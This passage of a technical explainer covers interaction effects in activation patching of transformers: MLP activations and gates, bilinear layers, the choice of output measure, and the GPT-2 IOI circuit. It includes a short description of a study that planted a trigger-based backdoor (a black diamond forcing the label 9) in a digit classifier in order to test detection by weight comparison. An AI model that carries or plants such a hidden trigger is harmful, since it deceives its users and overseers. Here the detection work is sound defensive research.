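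Baroni and colleagues replaced the activations of the three strongest confidence neurons in GPT-2 Medium with their averages. The loss rose in the original model but not in a version without LayerNorm. The change was smaller in a fine-tuned version that kept LayerNorm than in the original, so fine-tuning alone accounts for part of the difference. The model without LayerNorm was also more confident overall. Its predictions had an average entropy, a measure of uncertainty, of 2.53, compared with 2.86 in the original. The researchers suspect that losing these neurons isn't the only reason for the greater confidence.

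Baroni and colleagues found that attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate patching effects, was about as inaccurate without LayerNorm as with it. They patched the residual stream before each layer of GPT-2 small on 480 IOI prompts. The result was surprising because the derivative of a normalization step is zero for changes parallel to the stream vector, even when a large change of that kind has a real effect. For example, patching the stream from $(2, 1)$ to $(-2, -1)$ reverses the readout, but the gradient predicts no change. The result suggests that most of the error on this task comes from the model's other nonlinearities.

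## How do the activation functions and gates in MLP layers create interaction?

An MLP layer can only combine information that earlier layers have already brought to a position. In the plain design, neuron $i$ has a weight vector $w_i$, a bias $b_i$ and an output vector $o_i$. With an activation function $f$, the layer maps the normalized stream $x$ at that position to

$$\text{MLP}(x) = \sum_i f(w_i \cdot x + b_i)\, o_i.$$

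Everything here except $f$ is linear or a constant. GPT-2 uses GELU, which multiplies $z$ by the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$ and looks like a rounded ReLU. Applying $f$ to a sum generally gives a different result from applying it to each term and adding the results. Kobayashi et al. (2024) note in *Analyzing Feed-Forward Blocks in Transformers through the Lens of Attention Maps* that earlier methods for dividing a layer's output among the input tokens left out the MLP for this reason.

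Most current open models use a gated linear unit (GLU) instead. Each neuron has two weight vectors that read the stream, and it multiplies the two results after passing one of them through the activation function:

$$\text{GLU}(x) = \sum_i f(g_i \cdot x)\,(w_i \cdot x)\, o_i.$$

The factor $f(g_i\cdot x)$ is the gate, and $w_i \cdot x$ is the linear branch. The design is called SwiGLU when $f$ is SiLU (also called Swish), $f(z) = z/(1+e^{-z})$, and GeGLU when $f$ is GELU. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2025) lists Llama, OLMo, Mistral and Qwen2.5 among the models that use SwiGLU, and Gemma as using GeGLU.

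### A threshold that neither part clears alone

The AND formula $\max(0, x+y-1)$ is a ReLU neuron with two weights of 1 and a bias of $-1$. Its output is 0 unless both parts are clean.

GELU makes the AND less strict. The same neuron outputs $-0.16$ with neither part clean, 0 with one and 0.84 with both. The total effect is 1 and INT is 0.68, so either part alone recovers 16% of the effect. GELU's smooth bend near zero matters less when the inputs are larger in magnitude. If the neuron's input starts at $-3$ and each part adds 3, INT is 99.7% of the total effect.

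INT's share of the total effect also depends on how large the inputs are relative to the threshold. If the first part writes 3 instead of 1, it exceeds the ReLU neuron's threshold by itself and produces an output of 2. Both parts together produce 3, so INT is only a third of the total effect.

### What patching finds in the "Nobel Peace Prize" circuit

Heimersheim and Nanda describe a hypothetical circuit in which a head copies "Nobel" and a neuron raises the score of "Prize" only if it receives both "Nobel" and "Peace". The neuron therefore computes an AND. If the corrupted prompt consists of random words, noising identifies the embeddings of both words, the head and the neuron, because the behaviour needs all of them. Denoising one part at a time identifies only the neuron.

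The other input to the AND, "Peace", bypasses the head and reaches the neuron through the skip connection. The head has a PIE of 0 and an INT of 1. The neuron has a PIE of 1 and, if everything after it is linear, an INT of 0. Researchers therefore see the interaction when they patch the head that feeds the neuron, but not when they patch the neuron that computes the AND.

Heimersheim and Nanda suggest also corrupting one word at a time, to see which parts depend on which word. Working through the circuit gives three different results for the same head:

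| Words replaced in the corrupted prompt | Effect of denoising the head | Effect of noising the head | INT |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Nobel" and "Peace" | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| "Nobel" only | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| "Peace" only | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the second row, "Peace" is present in every run, so the head's output is enough to activate the neuron. In the third row, the head copies "Nobel" in both runs, so patching the head changes nothing and it looks irrelevant.

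Path patching can isolate individual connections by replacing a component's output only in the input to one chosen later component. Denoising two paths, from "Nobel" to the head and from "Peace" to the neuron, restores the behaviour. Noising everything else preserves the behaviour only if researchers also leave the path from the head to the neuron uncorrupted, because noising must leave the full circuit intact, while denoising needs only a cross-section of it.

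### A gate multiplies

Suppose the clean input moves a ReLU gate from 0 to 2 and the linear branch from 0 to 3:

| | Branch corrupted (0) | Branch clean (3) |
|---|---|---|
| **Gate corrupted (0)** | 0 | 0 |
| **Gate clean (2)** | 0 | 6 |

INT is 6, the whole effect. As with any product, it equals the change in one factor times the change in the other. Unlike the threshold neuron, the gate doesn't need inputs of a particular size, because anything times zero is zero. But it is a pure AND, where neither change has an effect alone, only if both factors start at zero. If the corrupted branch is 1 instead of 0, opening the gate alone produces 2, and INT falls to 4 of the total effect of 6.

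The linear branch can also be negative. If it moves from 0 to $-3$, the last product and INT are both $-6$. This is still an AND, because the effect requires both changes, but it lowers the output. To recognise it, researchers need to compare the sign of INT with that of the total effect, since the signs match here but differ in an OR gate.

Replacing ReLU with SiLU changes little in this example. SiLU is also 0 at 0, and at 2 it is 1.76, so the products are 0, 0, 0 and 5.28. The difference appears when the gate's input is slightly negative. A ReLU gate is then fully closed, but SiLU dips to about $-0.28$ before returning towards 0. Suppose the gate's input goes from $-1$ to 2:

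| | ReLU gate | SiLU gate |
|---|---|---|
| Neither clean | 0 | 0 |
| Only the gate clean | 0 | 0 |
| Only the branch clean | 0 | −0.81 |
| Both clean | 6 | 5.28 |
| **INT** | **6** | **6.09** |

With SiLU, denoising the branch alone moves the output slightly in the wrong direction, and INT is larger than the total effect. Gerstner and Schütze found neurons in trained models where these weakly negative values matter, although researchers often treat SiLU and GELU as if they were ReLU.

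A gated neuron can also require three components at once. Suppose the gate uses a ReLU, two components must both write to the gate's input to raise it above zero, and a third must supply the linear branch. The neuron then outputs zero if any of the three is missing.

A gated neuron behaves more like an AND between different signals when its gate and linear branch respond to different directions in the residual stream. If their weight vectors are identical, a ReLU-gated neuron squares its input whenever that input is positive, so a component that writes along the shared direction can affect the output by itself. If the vectors are orthogonal, a component that writes along only one of them affects the output only when something else in the residual stream supplies the other.

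Gerstner and Schütze compared these weight vectors in 12 models from six families and found that many neurons have roughly orthogonal gate and branch vectors. In some, the two vectors still seem to represent the same concept, which they call double checking. Others are conditional. In their example, the branch detects a prediction that the next word is "review", and the gate detects that a verb should come next. If the neuron's output vector points the same way as the branch vector, the neuron strengthens "review" when a verb is expected, so the component that writes "review" has a positive interaction with the verb signal. If the output vector points the opposite way, the neuron weakens "review" and the interaction is negative.

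In all 12 models, the median neuron in the early-middle layers strengthens the direction its branch reads, and the median neuron in the last layers weakens it. This evidence comes from the weights alone, so it shows what interactions the neurons can produce, but not how large they are on real prompts.

### Two neurons make a cap

ReLU is convex, so a ReLU neuron with a positive output weight can't produce the flat ceiling that an OR needs. A neuron with a negative output weight can. For example, if $s$ is the number of clean parts, $-\text{ReLU}(1-s)$ is $-1$ with neither part clean and 0 with one or both, so INT is $-1$. Two neurons can build a cap that starts at 0 instead, if the second has a higher threshold and a negative output weight:

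| Clean parts | Input $s$ | ReLU($s$) | ReLU($s-1$) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Either one | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| **INT** | | **0** | **+1** | **−1** |

The first neuron adds the two parts. The second computes their AND, and subtracting its output removes the excess when both parts are present, which turns the sum into an OR. The activation function alone therefore doesn't determine the sign of an interaction.

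In a transformer, the second neuron may be enough, because the skip connection already carries the sum of the two writes past the MLP layer. If both writes point in the same direction, one AND neuron writing in the opposite direction caps their total.

With GELU instead of ReLU, the two-neuron cap gives 0.16, 0.84 and 1.11, and INT is $-0.41$. A cap is flat on both sides of a rising stretch, like the activation plateaus in GPT-2 Large. Caps could explain why those plateaus depended on the MLP outputs, but the experiment didn't identify the neurons responsible.

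### Bilinear layers: reading interactions from the weights

In a standard MLP, the interaction between two writes to the residual stream depends on where they put each neuron's pre-activation relative to the bend in its activation function, so researchers have to run the model on particular prompts to determine it. A bilinear layer is a gated layer without the activation function, so each neuron outputs $(g_i\cdot x)(w_i\cdot x)\,o_i$.

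A bilinear layer's output in any direction $u$ is a weighted sum of products of pairs of inputs, written $x^\top Q x$. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, call $Q$ an interaction matrix and calculate it directly from the weights. They can take $Q$ to be symmetric because any antisymmetric part contributes zero to $x^\top Q x$.

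Suppose the mediator changes the layer's input by $m$ and the bypass changes it by $b$. Expanding the four outputs gives

$$\text{INT} = 2\,m^\top Q\, b.$$

The starting point $x$ cancels, so the same two changes interact by the same amount on every prompt, unlike two changes to a ReLU's input. Biases on the two branches don't affect this result, because they add only linear and constant terms. The formula applies to a single layer and to changes measured after normalization. Two stacked bilinear layers form a degree-four polynomial, whose curvature does depend on the prompt.

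Pearce and colleagues also split $Q$ into eigenvectors $v_i$ with eigenvalues $\lambda_i$, which turns the output into a sum of squares, $\sum_i \lambda_i (v_i\cdot x)^2$. An AND between two separate directions appears as a pair of eigenvalues with opposite signs, since

$$xy = \tfrac14(x+y)^2 - \tfrac14(x-y)^2.$$

If only $x$ is present, the two squares cancel. If $x$ and $y$ are both present and positive, the first one is larger.

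The researchers found this pattern in a six-layer model with about 33 million parameters, trained on a dataset of simple stories. One output feature is active on words such as "not" and "never" and makes words such as "good" and "safe" more likely to follow. Its largest interactions pair input features for negation with input features that predict negative words. Neither kind of input feature interacts much with itself, so the output feature needs both. The output feature's interaction matrix has two outlying eigenvalues, 0.62 and −0.66. When the feature is active, an estimate using only those two eigenvectors has a correlation of 0.76 with its true activation. The researchers say they cherry-picked this circuit.

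They also tested the approach on three bilinear language models with up to 335 million parameters. On inputs where an output feature was active, an estimate from a single eigenvector had an average correlation of about 0.65 with the feature's activation, and for most features two eigenvectors gave more than 0.75. This suggests that strong activations usually depend on only a few combinations of inputs. But the result also depends on the sparse autoencoder, a separately trained network that the researchers used to obtain the features. In one comparison, training the autoencoder 16 times longer raised the average two-eigenvector correlation from 0.17 to 0.59, while its reconstruction error barely changed.

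*Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* (2026) instead puts the products in an autoencoder, which it uses to look for structure in a language model's activations. It reports that many of these structures need several directions to describe. This approach does not describe the interactions inside the model's own MLP layers.

In *When Are Two Networks the Same?*, Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026) use the weights to compare whole models built from products. In one test, they trained a single-layer classifier of house-number digits, then added a backdoor that made it label any image with a small black diamond as a 9. They scored how clearly each method separated versions of the model from before and after the backdoor was added. Comparing outputs on clean images scored 0.09, while comparing the weights scored 0.24, or 0.43 for the part that produces the digit 9.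 Comparing outputs on images with the diamond scored higher, at 0.62, but requires knowing the trigger. Patching also misses interactions that no test prompt triggers, so working from the weights has an advantage here. Their largest language model had only two layers.

Using bilinear layers doesn't seem to reduce performance much. In a small language model, Pearce and colleagues measured a loss of 1.337 with bilinear layers and 1.321 with SwiGLU after training on the same amount of data, and the gap almost vanished when they matched training time instead. Riggs (2026), in *Tensor-Transformer Variants are Surprisingly Performant*, found the two about equal in models with roughly 500 million parameters. Models that also replaced softmax attention with products needed about 4% more data, but the same kind of model did much worse at the size of GPT-2 small.

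Deployed models still mostly use gates with an activation function, according to the survey *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026), and these gates have no exact interaction matrix. The survey also says that a bilinear layer requires training from scratch. Pearce and colleagues had already partly avoided this by fine-tuning TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, while gradually making its SiLU gates linear. The loss was about 0.05 higher than with ordinary fine-tuning, and the gap was still shrinking after 400 million tokens. However, this produces a different model, whose interactions may not match those of the original.

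### MLP layers in the Greater-Than circuit

For ordinary MLP layers, researchers have to measure interactions by intervening on the layers. On the Greater-Than task, Vaidyanathan and colleagues ablated pairs of the first four MLP layers of GPT-2 small over 1,000 prompt pairs. They replaced each layer's output either with its average over prompts whose year ends in 01 or with its output on the matching corrupted prompt, whose year also ends in 01. Their score was the average logit of the correct year endings minus the average logit of the others.

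| Pair | xINT, average output | xINT, output from corrupted prompt |
|---|---|---|
| MLP0 and MLP1 | −0.286 | −0.282 |
| MLP0 and MLP2 | −0.391 | −0.429 |
| MLP0 and MLP3 | −0.361 | −0.394 |
| MLP1 and MLP2 | +0.216 | +0.194 |
| MLP1 and MLP3 | −0.039 | −0.057 |
| MLP2 and MLP3 | +0.134 | +0.087 |

All six signs agree between the two methods, so they don't depend on the choice of replacement.

A negative xINT means that each layer matters less once the other is removed. MLP0 has negative values with all three later layers, which fits an earlier description of these layers as a chain in which the later ones use MLP0's output. Without MLP0, a later layer has less useful input, so removing it has less effect.

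A positive xINT means that removing either layer has a larger effect when the other is already gone. Ablating both MLP1 and MLP2 has an effect of 1.107. The effect of removing MLP1 is therefore 0.590 when MLP2 is missing, compared with 0.374 in the intact model, and the effect of removing MLP2 is 0.733 when MLP1 is missing, compared with 0.517. Vaidyanathan and colleagues conclude that MLP2's function overlaps with those of MLP1 and MLP3. As described earlier, MLP3 also uses MLP2's output, and this dependence alone would make the xINT of MLP2 and MLP3 negative. The measured xINT is the net of both effects, and here the overlap outweighs the dependence.

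These numbers don't show that the activation functions cause the interactions, because a linear model can also produce them. A linear chain can have a negative xINT, and a linear model can have a positive one if a later layer offsets an earlier one. Suppose layer A writes 1 and layer B writes 1 minus half of whatever A wrote, for a total of 1.5. Removing A lowers the total by only 0.5, because B then writes 1 instead of 0.5. Removing B also lowers it by 0.5, but removing both lowers it by 1.5, so xINT is $+0.5$.

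### Earlier evidence that MLP effects partly cancel

Kobayashi and colleagues had already found offsetting around MLP layers in GPT-2 and in BERT, an older model that fills in missing words. They compared estimates of how much each input token contributed to the vector at each position before the MLP, after it, and after the skip connection and the next normalization. The MLP changed the pattern of contributions, but the skip connection and normalization undid much of the change.

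The skip connection weakened the MLP's effect by adding back the vector from before the MLP, which in most layers was more than twice as long as the MLP's output. Normalization weakened it further because its learned scaling weights tended to shrink the few coordinates where the MLP's output was unusually large. Ignoring the 1% of coordinates with the smallest scaling weights reduced the MLP's measured effect on the pattern from 0.21 to 0.09 in BERT and from 0.15 to 0.02 in GPT-2.

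Kobayashi and colleagues suggest that this processing is partly redundant. But they measured how the tokens' contributions rank against each other, not how the model's predictions change. When the skip connection carries a large vector, that ranking can stay almost the same even if the MLP has added something that later layers depend on.

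## Can the choice of output measure create or hide interaction?

INT is a second difference of four outputs, so it depends on which number we use as the output. Researchers use the logit difference, the correct token's probability, which comes from the final softmax, and the natural logarithm of that probability. The softmax and the logarithm are both nonlinear, so if two components' effects add up on one of these scales, they generally don't add up on another.

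### The same four runs on three scales

Suppose a model has only two candidate tokens. The correct token's probability then depends only on the logit difference $d$:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-d}}.$$

Let $d$ be $-4$ in the corrupted run, and let two components each add 2 to it when clean:

| Clean components | Logit difference | Probability | Log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | −4 | 0.018 | −4.02 |
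| Either one | −2 | 0.119 | −2.13 |
| Both | 0 | 0.500 | −0.69 |
| **INT** | **0** | **+0.28** | **−0.46** |

The same four runs look additive, AND-like or OR-like, depending on the measure. The INT of the probabilities also depends on where $d$ starts. If $d$ starts at 0, the probabilities are 0.500, 0.881 and 0.982, and their INT is $-0.28$. If $d$ starts at $-2$, the INT is zero.

The curvature of each measure explains these signs. With two candidates, probability is an S-shaped function of the logit difference, like an attention weight, so it is convex below one half and concave above. The second derivative of log-probability with respect to the logit difference is $-p(1-p)$, which is never positive, so components that push the logit difference the same way are always OR-like in log-probability.

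A third candidate can reverse this. Suppose the correct token has logit 0, two rivals each have logit 4, and two components each lower a different rival by 8. The correct token's probability is 0.009 with neither component, 0.018 with either one and 0.965 with both. INT is $+0.94$ in probability and $+3.30$ in log-probability, because the correct token becomes the most likely only when both rivals are lowered. But the correct logit minus the rivals' average logit is $-4$ with neither component, 0 with either one and 4 with both, so the effects add and this measure hides the AND. A logit difference against only one rival would show no effect from one of the components.

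In general, let the measure be $Y = g(d)$, and let the mediator and the bypass change $d$ by small amounts $\Delta_M$ and $\Delta_B$. Then

$$\text{INT}_Y \approx g'(d)\,\text{INT}_d + g''(d)\,\Delta_M\,\Delta_B.$$

The first term is the interaction already present in the logit difference, which comes from attention, normalization and the MLP layers. The second comes from the curvature of the measure. The two terms can cancel. For example, if the four probabilities are 0.1, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.5, their INT is 0, but the corresponding logit differences of $-2.20$, $-0.85$, $-0.85$ and 0 have an INT of $-0.50$.

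Epidemiologists have the same problem. In the lung cancer data described earlier, smoking and asbestos interact positively when VanderWeele and Knol compare differences in risk, but negatively when they compare ratios. Smoking alone multiplies the risk by 8.6 and asbestos alone by 6.1, but both together multiply it by 40.9, which is only 0.78 times the product of the two. VanderWeele and Knol also note that if two exposures both have an effect, they must interact on at least one of these scales. Finding an interaction on some scale therefore shows little more than that both exposures have an effect.

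The right scale depends on the question. Suppose a drug raises the chance of a cure from 0.02 to 0.05 in people with one genotype and from 0.04 to 0.10 in people with another. The drug multiplies the chance by 2.5 in both groups, but 100 doses cure three extra people in the first group and six in the second. Someone deciding who gets the drug needs to know the differences. Similarly, probability is the right scale for asking how often a model will produce a given token, even if logits better describe how its components combine.

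### A confident model hides lost components

Near certainty, the probability curve is almost flat. Suppose two components each contribute 4 to a clean logit difference of 8:

| Ablated components | Logit difference | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 8 | 0.9997 |
| Either one | 4 | 0.982 |
| Both | 0 | 0.500 |
| **xINT** | **0** | **+0.46** |

Removing either component lowers the logit difference by 4, whether or not the other is present, and neither component changes its output when the other is removed. But removing one lowers the probability by less than two percentage points, while removing both lowers it by 50. A researcher who measured only probability could therefore conclude that the components are redundant and mistakenly report self-repair.

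Log-probability cannot exceed 0 but has no lower limit, so the measured effect of a component can depend on the direction of patching. Suppose the logit difference is $-4$ in the corrupted run, 0 in both patched runs and 4 in the clean run. Denoising then raises the log-probability by 3.33, while noising lowers it by only 0.67, although the logit difference changes by 4 in both cases. In this example, both effects are 0.48 when measured in probability, because the probabilities in the four runs are symmetric around one half.

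Heimersheim and Nanda show this kind of saturation with GPT-2 Medium and the prompt "The Eiffel tower is located in the city of". As they patch successive layers, a modest rise in the logit difference around layer 17 produces a jump in probability. The probability hardly changes after layer 18, so a component that acts there could look unimportant only because the model already assigns its answer a high probability.

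### Why researchers prefer the logit difference

Heimersheim and Nanda advise researchers to compute several measures, which takes little compute once the model has been run, and to trust the logit difference most when the measures disagree. Their main reason is that components add vectors to the residual stream, and the logit difference corresponds to a direction in that stream, apart from the final normalization. A component can therefore easily add a fixed amount to the logit difference, but not to the probability. They note that adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40. With two candidates, these increases occur at starting logit differences of about $-6.4$ and $-1.9$.

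Another reason to use the logit difference is that some components in the IOI task raise the logits of all names. Subtracting the "John" logit from the "Mary" logit removes this shared increase, while the probability of "Mary" includes it. The logit of "Mary" alone also includes it, and has an arbitrary baseline, since adding 1 to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. Subtracting the average logit over the vocabulary helps with the baseline problem.

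They are most critical of using discrete measures, such as accuracy and rank, in exploratory work. Suppose accuracy is 1 when the logit difference $d$ is positive and 0 otherwise, and two components each add 2 to $d$. If $d$ starts at $-3$, accuracy is 1 only when both components are present, which is an AND. If $d$ starts at $-1$, accuracy is 1 when either or both are present, which is an OR. The components' effects on $d$ are additive in both cases.

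The logit difference can make damage look like recovery. A corrupted run usually favours the wrong answer, so a patch that damages the model and makes all tokens equally likely raises the logit difference to 0. If the corrupted value is $-4$ and the clean value is 4, this patch appears to restore half of the behaviour. Probability avoids this problem in a real model, because an even spread over tens of thousands of tokens leaves the correct one with almost none. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend checking the two answers separately to see which moved.

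They also make exceptions for accuracy and KL divergence. Accuracy can suit a final test of a proposed circuit, which checks whether the model gets the answer right. KL divergence compares two whole probability distributions, so it suits questions about the full output. It also counts any deviation as a loss, so a circuit can't score well by leaving out heads that hurt performance. However, it also picks up changes unrelated to the task.

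### Has later work followed this advice?

Studies mostly measure output with the logit difference, though they change the measure for particular tasks. *Beyond Patching* (2026) calls the gap between the clean and corrupted logit differences the canonical measure of signal size in IOI-style analysis. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) says that a logit difference is often more informative than one token's probability. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) uses the logit difference for tasks with a single correct and a single wrong token, and a difference in probabilities for others. Interaction sizes are therefore not comparable between these two kinds of task.

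The last of these papers also tried KL divergence and reached similar conclusions, but in Pythia-160M some probabilities were so small that the computer rounded them to zero, which made the divergence infinite.

*Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching* (2025) studies questions with four answer options. It compares the change in the correct option's logit with the change in the average logit of all four, because a component can support the correct answer by lowering the logits of wrong ones. A logit difference between the correct option and one wrong option would reflect this only if the component lowered that wrong option's logit.

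Some studies use different output scales at different steps. *Failure by Interference* (2025) selects attention heads by how much patching them changes probabilities, then scores the resulting circuit by the correct token's logit divided by the largest logit. A head that changes logits where the probability curve is flat could be left out of the circuit even if it would affect the score.

These papers show that the logit difference has become the conventional measure, but none of them tests whether it is more accurate than other measures at showing how components combine. The argument for using it is still based mainly on the architecture.

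### Models that cap their logits

Some models bend the logits themselves. Google's *Gemma 2 report* describes soft-capping, which replaces each logit $z$ with

$$c \cdot \tanh(z/c).$$

The result lies between $-c$ and $c$. The Gemma 2 models use $c = 50$ for attention scores, before the softmax, and $c = 30$ for the final logits. The function is nearly linear around zero and flattens towards both ends. With the final cap, a logit of 10 becomes 9.6, 20 becomes 17.5 and 30 becomes 22.8. If two components each add 5 to a logit of 20, the capped logit has an INT of $-0.60$, while the original logit has an INT of 0.

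The cap also weakens the main advantage of the logit difference. Suppose "Mary" has logit 5 and "John" has logit 1. After capping, their difference is 3.95. If a component adds 20 to both logits, the capped difference falls to 2.34, although the uncapped difference is still 4. Researchers can avoid this by recording the logits before the cap, but the model's probabilities still depend on the capped values.

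Google's *Gemma explained* says that Gemma 3 replaced soft-capping with QK-norm, which normalizes the queries and keys before the model multiplies them, and that this improved accuracy and speed. QK-norm is also nonlinear, because it divides each query and key by a number that depends on all of that vector's entries. The Gemma documentation's *gm.nn.Gemma3_4B* page lists no cap on the final logits. That cap has since returned in Gemma 4, where the configuration file of a checkpoint on Hugging Face sets it to 30.

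### Effects that sum can still contain interaction

One response to scale dependence is to look for a scale on which direct and indirect effects always sum to the total. VanderWeele and Vansteelandt (2010), in *Odds Ratios for Mediation Analysis for a Dichotomous Outcome*, extended these effects from differences in risk to odds ratios, where the odds are $p/(1-p)$. The total odds ratio is the direct odds ratio times the indirect one, even if the exposure and the mediator interact, so the logarithms of the direct and indirect odds ratios sum to the logarithm of the total. With two candidate tokens, the log odds are the logit difference.

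Ban, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Testing Pre-trained Language Models' Understanding of Distributivity via Causal Mediation Analysis*, applied this to language models that judge whether one sentence follows from another. "Mia and Lin laughed" implies that Mia laughed, but "Mia and Lin pushed a rock" need not mean that each pushed one alone. They replaced verb phrases of the first kind with verb phrases of the second kind and measured the odds, $O$, that the model judged the conclusion not to follow. They then set neurons back to their values on the original sentence. In the notation used here, their decomposition is

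$$\ln\frac{O(a)}{O(a')} = \ln\frac{O(a)}{O(a, M(a'))} + \ln\frac{O(a, M(a'))}{O(a')}.$$

The noised run's odds cancel on the right side. The first term is the NIE, the effect measured by noising, and the second is the pure direct effect (PDE). These two effects add up to the left side.

This cancellation doesn't need log odds. The identities in the first section imply that $\text{TE} = \text{NIE} + \text{PDE}$ on every scale, because the NIE equals PIE plus INT. Ban and colleagues point out that Vig and colleagues had paired the PDE with the PIE, and that these are only guaranteed to sum to the total in linear models. Replacing the PIE with the NIE restored the sum, but the NIE still contains the interaction, as in the squaring example, where INT made up 2 of the NIE of 3.

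*Mediation analysis allowing for exposure-mediator interactions and causal interpretation* (Valeri and VanderWeele, 2013) shows this in its formula for the indirect effect, which includes the coefficient on the product of exposure and mediator. An example from SAS, a maker of statistical software, uses low birth weight as the mediator. The direct odds ratio of 1.363 and the indirect odds ratio of 1.253 multiply to the total of 1.707, yet the software attributes about 8% of the effect to interaction. That estimate is very uncertain, with an interval from −31% to 47%, but the two odds ratios would multiply to the total whatever the true share due to interaction.

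In DeBERTa-v2-xlarge, one of Ban and colleagues' models, a single neuron had an NIE of 0.67, compared with an average total effect of 0.86. Without the denoised run, we can't tell how much of the 0.67 the neuron would produce alone.

Their measure isn't linear in the logits either, because it pools two of the model's three labels, "neutral" and "contradiction". If all three logits start at 0 and two components each add 2 to a different one of the pooled labels, the log odds have an INT of $-0.87$. Any measure that pools several acceptable answers by adding their probabilities has this problem.

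### Interaction that no rescaling removes

Some interactions remain under every increasing change of scale. VanderWeele and Knol describe a trial of two breast cancer therapies, only one of which included tamoxifen. Patients under 50 with low progesterone receptor levels did better without tamoxifen, and all other groups did better with it. Epidemiologists call this a qualitative interaction. An increasing function preserves the order of the outcomes, so a treatment that helps one group and harms another does so on every such scale.

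The same holds for four runs of a neural network. If a component raises the output when another is corrupted and lowers it when the other is clean, no increasing function can make the two effects equal. But if each component's effect has the same direction whether the other is clean or corrupted, some increasing function makes the four outputs additive. In the squaring example, the square root turns outputs of 0, 1, 1 and 4 into 0, 1, 1 and 2, which are additive. Taking the log odds likewise removes the softmax interactions in the two-candidate examples, because it recovers the logit difference. A later section describes attention heads whose effect changes sign.

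VanderWeele and Knol add a limiting case, which they call pure interaction, where an exposure has an effect in one group and none in another. For example, certain genetic variants seem to affect the risk of lung cancer only in smokers. Perfect logic gates are also examples. An AND gate's outputs are 0, 0, 0 and 1, and applying any increasing function $f$ to them gives an INT of $f(1) - f(0)$, which is positive.

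However, a measured effect of zero on probability is weak evidence of a pure interaction. If a component raises a logit difference from $-12$ to $-10$, the probability rises only from 0.000006 to 0.000045. This change rounds to zero, even though the component has added the same 2 logits that it would add from any other starting point. Accuracy turns such small effects into exact zeros, so it can make a removable interaction look like a perfect gate.

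With a full vocabulary, the probability of "Mary" depends on the logits of all tokens, not only on the logit difference between "Mary" and "John". Suppose a component adds 1 to Mary's logit and 2 to John's. If each name starts with a probability of 0.01, the component raises Mary's to 0.025, because the other tokens lose probability. If another component has suppressed all the other tokens, so that each name starts at 0.50, the first component lowers Mary's probability to 0.27. This is a qualitative interaction in probability, and no rescaling of that probability can remove it. There is no interaction in the logit difference, because the first component lowers it by 1 in both cases.

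## What interactions appear in a circuit whose parts are already known?

Interaction scores are hard to interpret when nobody knows what the components do. The IOI task in GPT-2 small is a useful check because the roles of 26 of the model's 144 attention heads were already known when Vaidyanathan and colleagues computed PIE and INT for them. Wang, Variengien and colleagues had worked out those roles four years earlier in *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022). They traced effects back from the logits and also removed whole groups of heads at once. The model's logit for the right name was 3.56 higher on average than its logit for the wrong name, and it was higher on 99.3% of prompts.

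### What each group of heads does

In "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", the model has to output the name that appears only once. The circuit first detects that "John" is repeated and then copies the other name:

| Group | Heads | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate-token heads | 3 | At the second "John", attend to the first one and write its position |
| Previous-token heads | 2 | At the token after the first "John", record that "John" came just before |
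| Induction heads | 4 | At the second "John", use that record to find the token after the first "John", which also signals a repetition |
| S-inhibition heads | 4 | At the final "to", read the repetition signal and steer the name movers away from "John", the subject (S) |
| Name movers | 3 | At "to", attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
| Negative name movers | 2 | At "to", attend to "Mary" and lower its logit |
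| Backup name movers | 8 | At "to", affect the names' logits directly once the name movers are gone |

Wang and colleagues did not expect to find backup heads. They removed all three name movers to check that they had found every one, and the logit difference fell by only 5%. They then looked for heads that now affected the logits directly, and kept the eight that belonged to no other group and had an effect above 2%, a cutoff they call arbitrary. The backup label therefore comes from an ablation experiment, but not from PIE or INT.

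The circuit is also an imperfect reference for what the full model does. It kept 87% of the model's logit difference when everything outside it was ablated. But a search found sets of heads whose removal affected the circuit and the full model differently, with gaps of up to 3.09, and the researchers could not interpret most of those sets.

### Noising and denoising rank the heads differently

Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured every head on 1,000 prompt pairs, using the three-name corruption described earlier. In the table, L9H9 is head 9 in layer 9, counting both from zero, and all 144 heads are ranked from highest value to lowest.

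| Head | Group | PIE | INT | NIE | PIE rank | NIE rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L9H9 | Name mover | 2.575 | −2.281 | 0.294 | 1 | 12 |
| L9H6 | Name mover | 1.085 | −1.558 | −0.473 | 2 | 142 |
| L10H0 | Name mover | 0.821 | −0.443 | 0.378 | 3 | 10 |
| L8H6 | S-inhibition | −0.021 | 1.236 | 1.214 | 133 | 1 |
| L5H5 | Induction | 0.020 | 1.062 | 1.082 | 19 | 2 |
| L3H0 | Duplicate-token | 0.000 | 0.544 | 0.544 | 63 | 5 |
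| L4H11 | Previous-token | 0.001 | 0.451 | 0.451 | 62 | 7 |
| L11H10 | Negative name mover | −0.849 | 0.021 | −0.828 | 143 | 143 |
| L10H7 | Negative name mover | −1.614 | 0.365 | −1.249 | 144 | 144 |

Adding L9H9's clean output to a corrupted run has a large effect, but removing it from a clean run causes only a small drop. Adding L5H5's clean output to a corrupted run does almost nothing, while removing it from a clean run causes a drop of 1.082, nearly all of it due to interaction. L10H7 pushes the model away from the right answer in both tests, though somewhat less in the clean run.

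L9H6 is the oddest case. It appears to help by 1.085 under denoising but to hurt the model's performance under noising. Because its effect changes sign with the state of the bypass, no increasing rescaling of the output could remove this interaction.

Keeping the 26 heads with the highest NIE would recover 19 of the circuit's 26 heads and miss L9H6, both negative name movers and four of the backups. Four of the eight backups behave much like name movers, and noising lowers the rank of all four, from 4, 5, 6 and 12 by PIE to 20, 15, 21 and 128 by NIE.

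Keeping the 26 heads with the highest PIE would recover only 14 of the circuit's heads. It would miss eight of the nine duplicate-token, previous-token and induction heads, as well as L8H6, the head with the highest NIE. Ranking by absolute value would bring strongly negative heads back into either list, but not heads whose scores are close to zero.

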